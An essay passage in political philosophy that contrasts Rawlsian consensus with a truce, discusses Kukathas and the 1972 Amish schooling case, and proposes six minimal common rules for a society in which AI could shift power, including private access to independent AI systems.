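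Rawls distinguished a consensus on common rules from a truce. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe often tolerated each other only because neither side could win, and either would have imposed its faith if it had grown strong enough. A consensus should survive a shift in power because each side thinks the rules are right. This difference would matter a great deal if AI gave one side a decisive advantage. But people can't easily tell whether their neighbours are committed to the rules or just waiting until they are strong enough to break them, so it is safer to limit everyone's power as well.

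Rawls expected agreement only from people who are "reasonable", roughly those willing to live with others on fair terms. In his reply to Levy, Kukathas is suspicious of such theories because they let a reasonable majority use force against dissenters in the name of reason, even though every claim about what reason requires is made by particular people. He is right that people outside the consensus have to live under rules they don't agree to.

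Even minimal rules favour liberal ways of life. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. The parents believed that high school would draw the children into the modern world, and they may well have been right. Requiring two more years of school would have made it easier for the children to leave and so harder for the community to survive, while a liberal family would have lost nothing from the same requirement.

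Rawls accepted that no society has room for every way of life and that some will decline under fair rules. A law that lets a community keep its members ignorant of other ways of life isn't neutral either, because it favours the elders over the teenager who wants to leave. Common rules also protect illiberal groups, since the rules that let people leave a sect come with rules that stop a secular majority from closing it. These arguments are strongest when the rules are few. They justify making sure that people can leave a group, but not making the group itself liberal.

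### Six rules and what they cost

The arguments support a short list of rules, each of which takes something from somebody.

1. **Nobody may use force to gain power, or to keep it after losing an election.** A movement that believes God or history has chosen it to rule must accept defeats that it considers wrong.
2. **Every adult can vote and can challenge officials in an independent court,** which Pettit calls contestation. A town that wants its elders to decide everything can't take the vote away from residents who disagree.
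3. **People who leave a group can take their records and enough money to start again, and the group may not track them.** A colony that owns everything in common has to set some of it aside for people who reject its way of life.
4. **Children learn enough to be able to live outside the community that raises them.** Communities like the Amish lose some control over their children's upbringing, and probably some of their children.
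5. **Everyone can privately use an AI system that neither their own group nor the government controls.** A sect that considers outside AI corrupting can tell its members to avoid it but can't shut it out.
6. **Whoever enforces these rules may act only against the conduct and powers they name, and people can appeal to a court.** Members whose group makes them miserable in ways the rules don't cover will have to leave or put up with it.
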